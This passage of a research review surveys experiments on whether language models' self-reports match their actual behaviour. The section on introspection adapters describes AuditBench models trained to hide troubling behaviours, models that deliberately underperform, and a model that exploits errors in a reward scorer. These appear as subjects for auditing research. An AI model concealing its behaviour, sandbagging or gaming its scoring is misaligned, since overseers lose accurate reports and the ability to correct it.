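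L = −log p(e | q) + λ × KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

The first term trains the model to answer question q with the labelled explanation e. The second penalizes changes in its ordinary answers y relative to the original model, whose probabilities are p₀. With λ = 1 the behaviour still drifted somewhat, so some labels no longer described the trained model.

For example, suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so the label was that removing the hint changes the answer. If the trained model answers B with and without the hint, an accurate report contradicts that label. In such cases, the reports matched the model's current behaviour 79% of the time for multiple-choice hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the second loss term, the reports matched the original behaviour better than the current behaviour.

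One alternative explanation is that the changed behaviour was easier to predict. To check this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on explanations of the changed model. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself. This is good evidence of an own-model advantage, because the copy had the same architecture and starting weights.

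The result seems to conflict with the ties that Karvonen and colleagues found, but the difference in tasks may explain this. A model can work out a single multiple-choice answer internally as it reads the question, but it may not be able to work out how often a feature would appear in a long response.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the same internal state affected both the answer and the report. They copied activations from one question to another at many layers and tokens, and measured how much each replacement changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the second loss term. This test comes close to what a user needs because it connects the internal state to both the behaviour and its description.

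The reports could also cover newly learned behaviour. While training Qwen to explain its answers to ordinary questions, the researchers taught it arbitrary answers to nonsense questions but gave it no explanations for them. It later explained its behaviour on these questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A similar model that had never seen the nonsense questions explained the first model's behaviour no better than chance.

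For a reinforcement-learning agent, whose policy changes throughout training, this would mean that a designer need not collect new labels after every change. However, it is not fully clear when the effect occurs. When Guo and colleagues added random errors to the labels, the effect appeared only if at least about 70% of the labels matched current behaviour. Yet it also appeared when all the labels came from Llama, whose explanations matched Qwen's in only 53% of cases. A simple threshold cannot explain both results, and varying the learning rate gave further evidence against one.

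Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, changed models more deliberately, making hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behaviour, such as introducing errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, that made each version describe its own behaviour when questioned. A further stage of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

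The main test used AuditBench, an existing set of 56 models that have troubling behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An automated investigator identified the behaviour in 59% of cases when it used the adapter and 53% when it used the next-best tool. Because the same adapter produced different descriptions in different models, the differences in the models' weights must have caused the differences in the reports. The cause here is a learned tendency, rather than what a model is representing at a particular moment.

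The adapter also produced many false reports. With it, two models that deliberately underperformed described doing so in 33.0% of responses, but similar models without this behaviour also described it in 15.8% of responses. Another model had been trained to exploit errors in a system that scores responses. With the adapter, it described 16 of 52 behaviours, including one that training had not taught directly, but it never described the goal behind them. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the adapter gives models privileged access.

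### Accurate reports without self-report training

Accurate self-reports can also appear when training rewards only decisions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which researchers trained two models to make choices according to random preferences, such as how much weight to give price or noise. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for new preferences.

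The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense. The models also gave their reports in separate conversations, where they could not see their choices. But they might have learned facts about their preferences during training and retrieved those facts when asked, without monitoring how they made decisions.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence about the mechanism. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random weights for five attributes. From the choices, they estimated the weights p̂ that the model actually used. They then asked it to state its weights, p̃, and calculated

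task performance = corr(p̂, p)

faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃)

where p is the set of weights that training aimed to teach. This measure of faithfulness is correlational, because it compares reports with undisturbed behaviour.

In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accurate reports appeared well after accurate decisions:

| Point in training | Task performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
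| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The researchers never trained the model to report its weights. Smaller Qwen3 models in the same experiment also learned the decisions but did not learn to report their weights accurately.

To find where the model stored its preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the weights added in training from successive groups of layers. At step 3,000, decisions and reports both responded to these removals five to six layers earlier than at step 1,000. This may matter because the mechanisms that put information into words can only use preferences that an earlier layer has made available.

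A separate training experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained all 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports remained inaccurate. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate, probably because the model then had to store its preferences in those layers.

They also compared the added weights that mattered for decisions with those that mattered for reports in 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one character. The average similarity was 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. As a causal test, they switched on only the weights most important for one task and measured performance on the other. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer groups of weights to recover the same share of the effect.

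These results weaken the objection that the models merely retrieved a separate fact about themselves. If the same stored preferences drive both the decision and the report, a user can learn something about the cause of the decision from the report. However, the comparison is confounded because every accurate model in the pairs started from the step-3,000 checkpoint and every inaccurate one from the step-1,000 checkpoint, so other differences between the checkpoints may have contributed to the results. The similarity scores also overlap too much to classify a single model reliably.

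### When the prompt determines the report

A report may depend on the internal state and still depend heavily on the wording around the question. Konrad (2026), in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, changed the activations of three open models and asked them to report on states resembling emotions, using prompts that contained example reports. When the examples came from a different internal change, the models' reports moved towards the answers in those examples. Explicitly tying the report to the relevant mechanism reduced this effect.

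High accuracy can then be misleading. Suppose a model reports tension 90% of the time when both the internal change and the examples indicate tension, 50% when only one of them does, and 10% when neither does. A test in which the two always agree would find 90% accuracy. Varying them separately would show that each raises the rate of tension reports by 40 percentage points, so a user could not tell which of them had produced a given report.

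The best available evidence comes from experiments that hold the prompt fixed. In Lindsey's main test, the prompt was the same with and without an injection and never named the injected concept, so its wording cannot explain why the model named the right one. Guo and colleagues also found that changing activations changed the model's explanation. These experiments show that the state can influence the report, but not that it outweighs a misleading prompt. Konrad's proposal to vary the examples while keeping the internal change fixed would measure this.

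### What a report is about

Even when a state clearly causes a report, the report may misdescribe what the state does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection to the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which turns activations into text and back. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining its role.

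For example, a state that the method describes as a model's belief that someone is testing it may represent only the artificial style of the prompt. Making the prompt more realistic weakens the state, and changing the state by hand has the expected effects, but both results could occur under either interpretation.

One answer is to test predictions on which the competing descriptions disagree. Suppose a DaxDucks agent reports that the gavagai is in the green room. The state behind this report might be a belief about where the gavagai is or a plan to visit the green room. An experimenter could insert the state and then instruct the agent to collect a dax. A plan would still send the agent to the green room, while a belief about the gavagai would not. If the next instruction named the gavagai, the belief should lead the agent to the green room.

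Šekrst and Geld regard intervention as the best available standard. They give the example of a model that had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers swapped an internal feature associated with Texas for one associated with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This change supported the interpretation of the feature without relying on the model's own description. However, tracing and testing a computation in this way takes substantial work for each prompt.

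In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asks whom a self-report describes. A statement can be evidence about a model's internal state only if it refers to that model and depends on that state. Šekrst traced statements about consciousness through the training of two families of small open models. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the general text used in early training but common in the curated conversations used later. Those conversations are enough to explain the denials, and claims of consciousness from a model trained to make them would be no better evidence of its internal state.

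Reports about measurable behaviour can meet these conditions more easily. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen entirely on explanations of Llama's behaviour, Qwen's reports still matched its own current behaviour better than Llama's. Researchers can't check reports of consciousness this way because they have no independent measurement to compare them with.
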